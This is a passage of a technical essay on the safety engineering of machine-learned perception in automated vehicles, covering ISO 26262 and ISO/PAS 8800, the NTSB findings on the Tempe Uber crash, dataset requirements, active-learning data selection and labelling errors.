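Salay and colleagues sorted the 34 unit-level techniques in ISO 26262's software part into three classes. They assumed that developers use machine learning only inside individual units and program the architecture that connects them.

| Class | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directly applicable | Analysis of boundary values | The tester needs only inputs and outputs |
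| Applicable after adaptation | Walk-through | Reviewers cannot follow the weights directly |
| Not applicable | No multiple use of variable names | A trained model has nothing corresponding to this rule |

About 40 per cent of the 34 techniques, or roughly 14, do not apply, and the share is about the same among the highly recommended ones. A significant part applies directly, but most of the highly recommended techniques in this group belong to the lower safety levels, where less is at stake.

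The count weights all losses equally, but losing inspection is much more serious than losing the rule on variable names. That rule helps people understand code and find mistakes in it, so a network that has no variable names doesn't need it. Salay and colleagues propose that the standard state the intent of each technique, such as clarity, so that developers can achieve it by other means.

A calculation by Salay and Czarnecki is more informative. They list 83 methods, where the earlier paper counted 75, and ask how much verification and testing remains if either the specification or readability is missing. In their terms, verification means checking a design or its code against the level above, for example by inspection, and testing means running the software. For each safety level, the score is

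S = (sum of the weights of the usable methods) ÷ (sum of the weights of all methods)

where a recommended method has weight 1 and a highly recommended one has weight 2. The table gives the average over the four safety levels.

| | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, but unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian-detection network has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation, so its scores cannot exceed the lower figure in each column (26 per cent for verification and 52 per cent for testing). The figures also suggest that better partial specifications would mainly help testers and that more readable networks would mainly help reviewers.

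Salay and Czarnecki then went through the software part requirement by requirement and proposed changes, including these:

| Step | Proposal for a trained component |
|---|---|
| Writing software safety requirements | Write the strongest possible partial specification and add requirements for the dataset |
| Reviewing these requirements | Also check that they adequately cover the range of possible inputs |
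| Collecting data (new) | Check the dataset against its requirements and quantify its uncertainty |
| Training (new) | Check for differences between training and operating conditions, and check that the loss represents safety |
| Measuring code coverage | Use substitute measures designed for trained models |
| Choosing a test environment | Keep the requirement to match the vehicle closely, which matters even more for a network |

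These are two researchers' proposals, and they describe many of the methods as subjects of active research. Both analyses use the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, so a count based on the 2018 edition could differ somewhat.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car with an automated driving system developed by Uber struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the system's output second by second:

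| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
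| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time. But each time the system reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and so lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk where she crossed, because the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

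When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed its planned braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The design also limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds, more than the time left. The car was still travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her.

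The NTSB report does not state which parts of the system were learned and which were programmed. Object classification was probably learned, as was usual by 2018. Engineers seem to have programmed the one-second delay, the braking limits and the rule for discarding earlier positions. If so, reviewers could have read these rules in the code, and testers could have tested the path prediction on an object whose class kept changing.

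The crash is therefore weak evidence that learned perception cannot be verified. It more clearly shows the danger of omitting a foreseeable situation from a design and letting other software rely on an unstable classification. In its final accident report, the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from known kinds of limitation in its system, including the system's inability to predict the path of a pedestrian crossing midblock. The NTSB also criticised the company's lack of risk assessment mechanisms.

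Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. It ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this simulation itself. The new version also contained other changes, so the result does not show how much each correction contributed.

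### Steps that still apply

Hazard analysis is largely independent of how engineers build a component. They can rate the danger of failing to brake for a pedestrian before choosing between a neural network and a conventional program. However, Salay and colleagues want a broader definition of "hazard", since ISO 26262 considers only harm from malfunctions. A driver who trusts the automation too much may stop watching the road even though nothing has malfunctioned. In the Tempe crash, the safety operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

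Black-box tests also still apply, because the tester needs only inputs and outputs. Testers can divide the inputs into groups, such as day and night or adults and children, and test each group. They can also test boundary cases, such as the smallest figure the network must detect. But a failed test means something different for a network, because a programmer can correct the limiter until it passes every known test, whereas a network normally fails some. Salay and Czarnecki observe that engineers accept a very low failure rate in hardware because they cannot eliminate random failures, but that ISO 26262 makes no such allowance for software. Developers could add each failed test image to the training data, but that image would then no longer be an independent test.

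In fault injection, engineers deliberately damage a system to see how it reacts. They can break connections in a neural network or change its weights at random, much as they would corrupt a variable in a program. This helps assess the effect of a memory fault, but it reveals little about how an undamaged network handles a pedestrian unlike those in its training data.

The code and hardware that run the network need the same verification as any other code and hardware. If a programmer swaps the red and blue values of the camera image, recognition may suffer even though every weight is correct. An ordinary code review can find this mistake. Engineers can also check memory use and whether the computer processes each image in time.

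Salay and Czarnecki rule out back-to-back comparison of a model with the code derived from it, but this test seems useful here. Developers often convert a trained network to use less precise numbers so that it runs faster on the vehicle's computer. Running both versions on the same images shows whether the converted network misses pedestrians that the original detected.

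## Writing safety requirements for data

Engineers can trace a network's safety requirements only as far as its data, so the data need requirements too. A data requirement is a checkable statement of what a dataset must contain or how people must label it. For example, it may state that the box around a stop sign must enclose the whole sign. ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, makes writing and checking such requirements part of the safety work.

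Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the specification to a network that finds traffic signs in camera images. The example, published by the British standards body BSI, focuses on stop signs. A car that misses one may drive into crossing traffic. If the network detects a stop sign where there is none, the car may brake and be hit from behind.

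### The dataset lifecycle

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which ISO already lists for revision, sets out a dataset lifecycle that follows the V-model. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, engineers first derive dataset requirements from the network's safety requirements and the operational design domain (ODD). In the design phase, they decide where the data will come from, what to record about each image, and how to divide the images between training and testing. In the implementation phase, they collect, generate and label the data.

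Once the dataset is finished, counting the stop-sign images with heavy rain is verification, and testing whether those images prepare a network for real rain on British roads is validation. The dataset needs maintenance as long as the vehicles are in use, because signs, cameras and roads change.

Some of these checks are easy to automate. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a dataset that must contain at least 10,000 images, all labelled. A dataset of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have labels, which reveals that a batch was not labelled. However, 10,000 almost identical labelled images of one junction would pass, so a minimum number is of little use without requirements on content.

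Engineers must also be able to trace data requirements to safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that tracing must work in both directions. If somebody wants to delete the night images to save storage, an engineer can use these links to look up which safety requirement depends on them.

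ISO/PAS 8800 names nine safety properties of datasets. The table gives a possible defect in the stop-sign data for each.

| Property | Possible defect |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Boxes are several pixels too wide |
| Completeness | There are no stop signs at night |
| Correctness | Some stop signs carry the label "give way" |
| Independence | Consecutive frames of one video are in both the training and the test set |
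| Integrity | A copying error has damaged some of the files |
| Representativeness | Nearly all images come from one city |
| Temporality | The images predate a change in the design of a sign |
| Traceability | Nobody knows which camera took an image |
| Verifiability | A requirement demands "enough" rain without giving a number |

### From missed signs to a test score

Hawkins begins with the whole vehicle, for which a safety analysis sets the number of stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this number by the number of stop signs the car is likely to pass over that distance gives the permissible probability of missing any one sign. Hawkins gives no figures for this step, but one permitted miss among 500 signs, for example, would give a probability of 0.2 per cent.

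The camera delivers many frames (single images) of each sign. The system architect therefore works out how many frames with a correct detection the car needs before it can respond safely. The car must also detect the sign early enough to stop comfortably at its maximum speed on a poor road surface. Three safety requirements (SR) for the network result:

- SR1: it detects stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
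- SR2: where there is no stop sign, it reports none, with a probability above 99 per cent per frame.
- SR3: it places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

A network can meet a requirement on frames and still miss some signs entirely. At 50 km/h a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds. A camera that takes ten frames a second delivers 58 in this time, so SR1 allows about three missed frames per sign on average. If misses were independent of each other, the network would almost never miss a sign in every frame. But a branch that hides half the sign hides it in most of the 58 frames. A network that detects 19 signs in every frame and the twentieth in none also reaches 95 per cent. It would meet SR1, although the car might drive past every twentieth stop sign. Only a separate limit on signs missed in all frames would rule this out.

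Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues face a similar difficulty with a module that decides whether the car is inside its ODD. They require at least 99 per cent correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. If the module classifies five times a second, the minimum rate they set for its confidence score, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. The first limit would allow 1,800 of these to be wrong, but the second allows only one. They offer the derivation only as a proof of concept, but an engineer specifying data for this module would need to know which limit applies.

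For developing the network, Hawkins replaces the three requirements with one score. Machine learning requirement 1 (MLR1) sets a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. To calculate average precision, a tester sorts the boxes that the network has reported by confidence, highest first. A box is correct if it overlaps the labelled box sufficiently. At each correct box, the tester notes the precision so far, which is the share of boxes down to this point that are correct. The sum of these values, divided by the number of signs actually present, is the average precision. Suppose the images contain four stop signs and the network reports a correct box, another correct one, a wrong one and a third correct one. The fourth sign, which it never finds, contributes zero:

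average precision = (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.69

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision values for the object classes. Some benchmarks also average over several overlap thresholds, and the exact formula varies slightly between benchmarks.

A network can reach an average precision of 0.90 and still violate SR1, which requires it to find 95 per cent of the stop signs. If it finds 90 per cent of them and never raises a false alarm, its precision is 1 at every sign it finds, so its average precision is exactly 0.90.

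It can also violate SR3. Suppose a sign 75 centimetres wide appears about 19 pixels wide at a distance of 80 metres. If the network draws the box one pixel too narrow and one pixel too low, it still overlaps the correct box by about 90 per cent, which is excellent by the usual standards. But software that estimates distance from the size of the box would place the sign more than four metres too far away.

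Hawkins acknowledges that using a composite score requires understanding how the three measures combine. He wants developers to calculate distances from the images and show that a box too inaccurate for the mAP limit also violates SR3. But safety depends on showing that every box accurate enough for the mAP limit also meets SR3, which this check doesn't do. It seems better to keep three separate limits and use mAP only to compare candidate networks.

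*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 more generally for assuming that somebody has already broken down the tolerable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has done this for level 3 systems, which drive themselves under certain conditions and ask the driver to take over when necessary. Hawkins's example partly supports this criticism, since it gives the 95 per cent figure but not the calculation behind it.

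### Requirements for the images

A second machine learning requirement, MLR2, extends the 0.90 requirement to a list of difficult conditions such as rain, fog and damaged signs. Hawkins derives five data requirements (DR) from MLR1 and MLR2 and groups them under four headings. The dataset has about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of traffic sign.

| Heading | Requirement | How Hawkins checks or meets it |
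|---|---|---|
| Relevance | DR1: images are sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's camera | The camera is a different one, with comparable performance and identical resolution |
| Relevance | DR2: all signs are signs found on UK roads | Developers remove images of signs that the UK does not use |
| Accuracy | DR3: each box encloses the entire sign, even where something hides part of it | Labelling staff receive training, and reviewers check random samples |
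| Balance | DR4: each sign in the UK regulations has the same number of samples | Developers merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and leave out surplus speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | DR5: there are samples of each viable combination of the listed conditions | Heavy rain is too rare, so developers add synthetic images |

The check for DR2 removes data that is wrong for Britain but does not add the data that is missing. DR4 could expose this gap, because British signs with no German counterpart have no samples. Some differences do not appear in the list of signs. British traffic drives on the left, so signs tend to appear on the other side of the image, and a network may have learned where to expect them. Similarly, nobody had specified the length of cars for the detector trained near Karlsruhe, and its boxes were the wrong size in America. The harm is probably limited for stop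 signs, because both countries use a red octagon with the word "STOP", but the rest of the 43 classes need a closer look.

As Hawkins words it, DR4 covers every sign in the regulations, so merging the wildlife warnings meets the requirement only by changing the classes. The merger may be reasonable, since a car hardly needs to brake differently for deer and for cattle, but the developers should record it as a change to the requirement and give a reason.

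The synthetic images are a more serious weakness. Hawkins produces fog with simple mathematical models, and rain and glare with generative AI. People inspect a random sample of the AI-generated images. They can judge whether the rain looks realistic, but the network may respond to details they overlook, such as streaks that recur in every generated image. People outside the development team assemble the verification data, but they also use artificially altered images where real ones are unobtainable. If the same generator supplied the rain for both sets, a network could pass because it handled that generator's streaks, even if it failed in real rain. A few hundred photographs of signs in real heavy rain, kept for testing, would be much better evidence.

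### Counting the combinations

DR5 is the hardest of the five to meet. Hawkins lists these conditions:

| Feature | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Part of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe | 3 |

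This makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins wants the conditions represented for all classes, so 43 classes give 74,304 cells to fill. Even if the 52,000 images were spread as evenly as possible, more than 22,000 cells would stay empty.

DR5 covers only "viable" combinations, so engineers can exclude impossible ones. Suppose they decide that glare comes only from the sun, so it cannot occur in the dark or in dense fog. This removes 648 combinations and leaves 1,080, or 46,440 cells across all classes. There are now more images than cells, but only about 1.1 per cell, and Hawkins sets aside a fifth of the images for internal tests.

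Real images are far from evenly distributed across conditions. If 2 per cent show heavy rain, 20 per cent show darkness and 1 per cent show a severely damaged sign, and these conditions occur independently, one image in 25,000 shows all three. The whole dataset would contain about two such images across all 43 classes.

Software testers have the same problem with combinations of settings, and they usually compromise on pairwise coverage. For any two features, every pair of levels must occur together in at least one case. Rain and fog have four levels each, which makes 16 pairs, and each case can contain only one of them, so at least 16 cases are necessary. Each case also covers one pair for every other two features, so the total need not be much higher. For 43 classes, the minimum is 43 × 16 = 688 images.

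Pairwise coverage can miss errors that occur only when three or more conditions coincide. The six features have 847 combinations of three levels. Each case contains 20 of them, so 16 cases contain at most 320, or 38 per cent. Covering all 847 would take at least 64 cases per class. On the advice of domain experts, Hawkins adds one such combination, a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, to the verification data.

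Another reason for caution is that pairwise coverage comes from testing written programs, where a single run through a faulty branch often exposes the fault. A single image of a damaged sign in heavy rain is weak evidence about a network, which may detect this sign and miss the next. One image is also far too little to train on. Pairwise coverage is therefore a useful minimum for revealing gaps, but engineers still have to decide how many images each case needs.

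All these counts depend on the list of features. Hawkins calls his list simplified, and it omits snow and the distance to the sign, although SR1 covers every distance up to 80 metres. Adding distance with three levels would raise the number of combinations from 1,728 to 5,184.

### Hazard analysis of a dataset

Engineers can look for missing requirements with the methods they use to find hazards in machinery. One of these is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for which IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is a general guide. A team takes each intended property of a system and combines it with guide words such as "no", "less" or "wrong" to think of possible deviations. Applied to the stop-sign data, this might give:

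| Guide word | Deviation | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| No | No stop signs with snow on them | The network misses snow-covered signs |
| Less | Too few signs that are half hidden | The network misses signs behind branches |
| More | Far more speed-limit signs than stop signs | The network tends to report unclear signs as speed limits |
| Wrong | Boxes enclose only the visible part of a sign | The car places the sign too far away |

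The team then writes a data requirement to address each deviation that matters. DR3 addresses the last row, and the first row would lead to a new requirement for snow. The data safety guidance from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) adds the guide word "insufficient" for data. It also includes a "Goldilocks" property, meaning there should be neither too much data nor too little.

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from a known hazard back to its causes:

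```
A car passes a stop sign in heavy rain without braking
└─ AND
   ├─ The network misses the sign
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ too few training images with heavy rain
   │     ├─ wrong labels on these images
   │     └─ synthetic rain in training unlike real rain
   └─ Tests before release did not reveal the weakness
      └─ OR
         ├─ too few test images with heavy rain
         └─ synthetic rain in testing unlike real rain
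```

The hazard arises only if both branches under the AND occur, but synthetic rain could cause both. If one generator supplies both the training and test sets, a single defect in it can cause the hazard despite the tests. The tree thus leads to another data requirement, that the test set must contain real images of heavy rain.

Abbaspour and colleagues recommend using HAZOP and fault trees together with two other methods. Engineers can use FMEA to check the labelling process step by step, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find unsafe decisions in a whole system, including its human operators. A data team might, for example, decide to release a dataset before anyone has corrected its labels. HAZOP takes a lot of work and depends on which experts take part, while a fault tree can only start from a hazard that someone has already identified. Abbaspour and colleagues say an advantage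 of fault trees is that engineers can use them to quantify risk. This seems optimistic for datasets, since nobody knows the probability that a shortage of 500 rain images leads to a missed sign.

### How companies specify data

Interviews with practitioners suggest that orderly data requirements are not yet the norm. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn et al., 2023) and *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah et al., 2023) each report seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies. The first paper examines data and labelling and the second examines requirements in general, but both apparently drew on the same interviews, so their findings are probably not independent. Heyn and colleagues interviewed people at three car manufacturers, a supplier and a labelling company between December 2021 and April 2022. A later study credits Heyn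 and colleagues with identifying gaps in how the Swedish car industry specifies its data.

*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) focuses on labelling instructions. Between September 2024 and February 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations. Many companies keep their labelling guidelines under version control and refine them with the labellers' help, but one researcher at a supplier called the definition of labelling requirements "mostly an ad hoc process" that develops while the company is already collecting data.

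Teams were unsure, for example, whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Another participant said that labellers differ in how they interpret an instruction to mark only the visible parts of an object. For traffic signs, DR3 avoids this problem because it requires a box around the entire sign, although the labeller then has to guess where the hidden edge lies. A data scientist saw a contradiction between keeping guidelines concise and covering every detail. Companies often discover the difficult cases only during labelling. They then change the instructions and send finished batches back for correction. Until the corrected batches return, the dataset contains labels made under two sets of rules.

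Budgets also affect data quality. Participants reported that halving the share of labels that people review left misclassifications in the unchecked data. One said that correcting errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start.

These are practitioners' accounts, and Saeeda and colleagues did not measure how unclear instructions affected a network's error rate. They also say little about ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, halfway through the interviews.

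### Human performance as a yardstick

Hawkins's list distinguishes low, medium and high rain, but someone still has to define how much rain is "high". *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu et al., 2022) proposes basing such limits on human performance. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either. Experiments with human participants show how much an image can be blurred or darkened before people begin to fail, and the network would have to work up to that point too.

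This gives engineers a reason for a limit that would otherwise be arbitrary and indicates how severe the conditions in the dataset need to be. Hawkins uses a similar standard for fog, requiring the network to spot stop signs at least as well as a competent human driver.

A requirement based on human performance does not ensure safety where people fail too. If fog hides the sign from everybody, a network that misses it meets the requirement, and the car may still drive into the junction. A careful human driver would have slowed down long before then. The car therefore needs a requirement for the whole system, and Hawkins mentions that operation could be permitted only up to a certain level of fog.

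### What data requirements cannot guarantee

The main objection to this work is that a network can behave badly even when its training data meet every requirement, for instance because it learned a shortcut or had an unlucky random seed. Hawkins's procedure allows for this by training many candidate networks on the development data and keeping only those that meet MLR1 and MLR2 on the internal test data.

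Data requirements are usually defended as one line of evidence alongside tests of the finished network, and ISO/PAS 8800 does not claim more for them. Its introduction says that the uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast to set detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. The specification therefore focuses on principles for building a safety argument for each project, in which the data requirements support some of the claims.

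The reply is partly right, because each kind of evidence can reveal problems the other misses. A test can expose a shortcut in a network whose training data looked faultless, while a requirement to include snow in the data can expose a gap that testing would miss if the test set also lacked snow. But the two are less independent than they seem when engineers derive both the training data and the test data from the same list of conditions. Hawkins's list omits snow, so a dataset without snow would pass the completeness check, and a network that fails in snow could pass a test based on the same list.

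## Collecting, selecting and labelling training data

Once a team has written its data requirements, it must find suitable images among far more recordings than anyone could label. Developers of automated vehicles do this in a cycle called a data engine or data flywheel. Abbaspour and colleagues mention Tesla, Aurora and Momenta as companies with such a cycle. They describe how engineers find wrong detections and wrong labels in a working system, send these cases back for relabelling, retrain the network and install it again.

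| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What engineers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Data requirements, vehicles, routes | Raw sensor recordings | Which conditions the data can cover |
| Select | Recordings | A small share of the frames | Which special cases get attention |
| Label | Frames and instructions | Labelled examples | What counts as a pedestrian |
| Check | Labelled examples | A corrected dataset | Which label errors are tolerable |
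| Train | Dataset and loss | Weights | How much each kind of error counts |
| Find errors | The network and new recordings | A list of failures | Which failures to pursue first |

Programmers used to make most of these decisions in code, for example by adding a condition for long coats to a pedestrian rule. In a data engine, an engineer instead searches the recordings for people in long coats and sends the images to the labellers. The new data is harder to review than a code change because it consists of thousands of files whose effect is unknown until after training.

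### Recording

Development vehicles can store all their sensor data. Abbaspour and colleagues treat the choice of routes as an optimisation problem of covering the conditions missing from the training data in as few kilometres as possible.

Customers' cars drive much farther but cannot upload everything. A manufacturer can equip them with triggers, short programs that save a few seconds of sensor data when a certain condition holds:

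```
if driver_braking > 4 and not obstacle_reported:
    save_last_seconds(10)
```

This trigger saves the last ten seconds if the driver brakes harder than 4 m/s² while the network detects nothing ahead. Other triggers can compare camera and radar data, or look for objects that the network detects in one frame but not the next. A manufacturer can also run a new network without giving it control of the car, and save the scenes in which its plan differs from what the driver does. Triggers are conventional code, so a colleague can review them as they would the speed limiter.

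### Choosing frames to label

In active learning, the current network helps choose the frames that people will label. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020) describes how the chip company NVIDIA did this for driving data.

The simplest method picks frames about which the network is uncertain. If the network gives a probability p that there is a pedestrian at some position in the image, its uncertainty is the entropy

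H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1, when p is 0.5, and approaches 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The network's confidence of 0.2 for the pedestrian at dusk gives an entropy of 0.72, while a confidence of 0.99 would give 0.08. A program calculates the entropy at every position and combines the results into one score for the image. Taking the maximum makes the score depend on a single position, while taking the average gives crowded scenes higher scores.

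A network can be uncertain because the image is too blurred for anyone to recognise the object, or because its training data contained too few similar examples. Another label helps mainly in the second case. To tell the two apart, developers train several networks independently and look for disagreement, which Haussmann and colleagues measure as mutual information:

disagreement = H(average of the p values) − average of the H(p) values

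If two networks both give 0.5, the disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0. If one gives 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average is again 0.5, but each network is fairly certain, with an entropy of 0.47, so the disagreement is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53.

Both methods tend to pick near-duplicates from video because neighbouring frames get similar scores. Diversity methods reduce this problem. A network first converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar numbers. The core-set method then repeatedly adds the image farthest from all those already chosen. Haussmann and colleagues multiplied this distance by the uncertainty. In a trial with 10,000 selected images, the best version scored 71.3, against 70.4 for selection by score alone and 69.7 for random selection.

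Engineers can also search for specific scenes. Some models trained on captioned pictures produce embeddings for both text and images, so an engineer can type "person pushing a bicycle at night" and get the frames whose embeddings are closest to that of the text. A picture of a known failure can also serve as the query. Abbaspour and colleagues combine this kind of search with map data and filters for recorded conditions such as weather. Such a search can find more scenes like the one in Tempe, but only after somebody thinks to look for them.

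### Comparisons with random selection

Haussmann and colleagues compared active learning with random selection on 847,000 already labelled images. They began with 100,000 images and added 200,000 in each of three rounds, chosen either at random or by how much six networks disagreed about them. In one variant, the program could reselect images already in the training set, which required no new labels. They measured performance by mean average precision, averaged over several object sizes.

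| Training images | Random | Disagreement, new images only | Disagreement, repeats allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 70.8 (277,000 different images) |
| 500,000 | 68.5 | 70.5 | 71.9 (355,000) |
| 700,000 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 73.2 (402,000) |

Training on the whole collection gave a score of 69.0, so the network trained on 402,000 different images did better than one trained on more than twice as many. Choosing the right new images explains only part of this result. Without repeated images, the lead over random selection shrank to 0.3 points, partly because both methods had used most of the collection by then. Repeating a difficult image works like re-weighting, because its loss counts twice. Bicycles gained most (65.3 against 56.5 with random selection), while the score for cars fell slightly, from 92.3 to 91.9.

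Counting images understates the labelling effort that active learning requires, because the selected images often contain more objects to label. In a single round, selection by disagreement scored 75.3 against 73.4 for random selection, but its images contained 4.8 million boxes, compared with 3.7 million for random selection. *Box-Level Class-Balanced Sampling for Active Object Detection* (2025) reports that, on everyday photographs, leading methods for selecting whole images did not beat random selection with one common detector when the researchers measured labelling effort in boxes. The method in *IDEAL-M3D* (2025) selects single objects instead, and on KITTI it matched the performance of full labelling with 50 to 60 per cent of the boxes.

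NVIDIA's team also used its method to select 19,000 images from two million unlabelled night images, and compared them with 19,000 chosen by human experts. Bicycle detection improved by 5.9 per cent with the automatic selection and 1.4 per cent with the experts' selection, but the test images came from both selections. On test images from the experts' selection alone, the gains were 3.2 and 2.3 per cent for bicycles and almost equal for people.

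More recent studies disagree about selection by uncertainty. *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested it on KITTI and BDD100K, another public driving dataset. Selecting by entropy gave a mean average precision up to 7 points higher than random selection, and the best methods approached the performance of the full dataset with 45 per cent of the images. However, the ranking depended on the test images. When the researchers divided the validation set into 100 subsets, the order of five methods ranged from identical to completely reversed.

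In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that selecting training clips by uncertainty worked much worse than selecting them at random for an end-to-end driving network. They started with 1,000 ten-second clips and added 4,000 from a pool of 31,539. They scored driving by combining nine measures, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

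| Selection of the 4,000 clips | Driving score |
|---|---|
| No added clips | 72.0 |
| Most uncertain | 73.5 |
| Random | 80.4 |
| Most diverse (core-set) | 83.6 |
| MOSAIC | 84.3 |

A planner may be uncertain simply because several paths are equally good, which could explain the poor result. MOSAIC, the researchers' own method, instead estimates from small trial runs how much each group of clips would improve the score. In this experiment the groups were four cities. The method assumes that n clips from one city raise the score by

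a × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

where a is the largest possible gain and τ determines how quickly the gain levels off. The next clip is then worth about (a/τ) × e^(−n/τ). Suppose a is 4 and τ is 500 for one city, and a is 10 and τ is 4,000 for another. The first clip is worth 0.008 points in the first city and 0.0025 in the second. The program therefore takes about 580 clips from the first city before the second becomes equally valuable. In the experiment, it started with Boston and Singapore and later added mostly clips from Pittsburgh. It matched the score of random selection with about 18 per cent as many clips.

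A selection method that helps a pedestrian detector may therefore harm another network. Developers should keep a randomly selected training set for comparison.

### Instructions and disagreement

The labelling instructions are in effect part of the network's specification. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) identifies 18 types of labelling error from 19 interviews across the automotive supply chain. Most of the interviewees apparently also took part in the researchers' study of labelling requirements.

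Some of these errors are slips, such as labelling a van as a car. Others arise before labelling starts, for example from ambiguous instructions or from unsynchronised sensors that show one object in two places. A quality expert at a labelling company complained that labellers repeat mistakes because they get no feedback while they work. A verification expert at a car manufacturer noted that nobody can write guidelines for unknown scenarios. Saeeda and colleagues dropped error types that came up three times or fewer, so their list may lack rare but dangerous ones.

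Even with clear instructions, people disagree about what they see. Most datasets hide this disagreement by storing only one answer per object. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four well-known datasets and had at least 11 people classify each object. Their answers can be stored as a soft label, which gives the share of people who chose each class. If seven people choose "pedestrian" and four choose "cyclist", the soft label is 0.64 for pedestrian and 0.36 for cyclist. Training on soft labels pushes the network's confidence towards these shares. Engineers can also use soft labels to find cases where the instructions need another rule.

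### Wrong and missing labels

Penquitt and colleagues compared their new labels with the original ones. One count included all objects, and a stricter count included only objects at least 40 pixels high on which the labellers largely agreed. The percentages are relative to the number of original labels.

| | Missing | Badly placed box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all objects | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
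| KITTI, strict count | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes, all objects | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes, strict count | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The 57.4 per cent overstates how careless KITTI's labellers were, because Penquitt and colleagues counted objects as missing even in areas that the labellers had marked "don't care" and deliberately left unlabelled. The strict count, however, is too lenient for safety because it ignores anyone who appears less than 40 pixels high. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a person 1.7 metres tall falls below that height beyond about 31 metres, and a car travelling at 50 km/h needs nearly that distance to stop.

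Other checks of KITTI also found many errors. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports that correcting 97 images involved adding 430 boxes, 425 of them for cars, and adjusting 494. According to *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), at least 18 per cent of the pedestrian labels are missing or inaccurate.

The harm to a network depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose labellers overlook a share q of a certain kind of pedestrian, and the network cannot distinguish these people from the labelled ones. Training treats the unlabelled people as background, so the average loss for this kind is

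−(1 − q) × ln(p) − q × ln(1 − p)

The expected training loss is lowest when the network's confidence p equals 1 − q, where q is the fraction of pedestrians that labellers overlook. If labellers overlook 18 per cent of all pedestrians at random, the network's confidence settles at about 0.82, and software with a threshold of 0.5 still reports them. If they overlook 60 per cent of the people half hidden behind parked cars, its confidence for those people settles at about 0.4, and the software reports none of them. This calculation is idealised, but it shows why an average label-error rate is not enough to judge a dataset.

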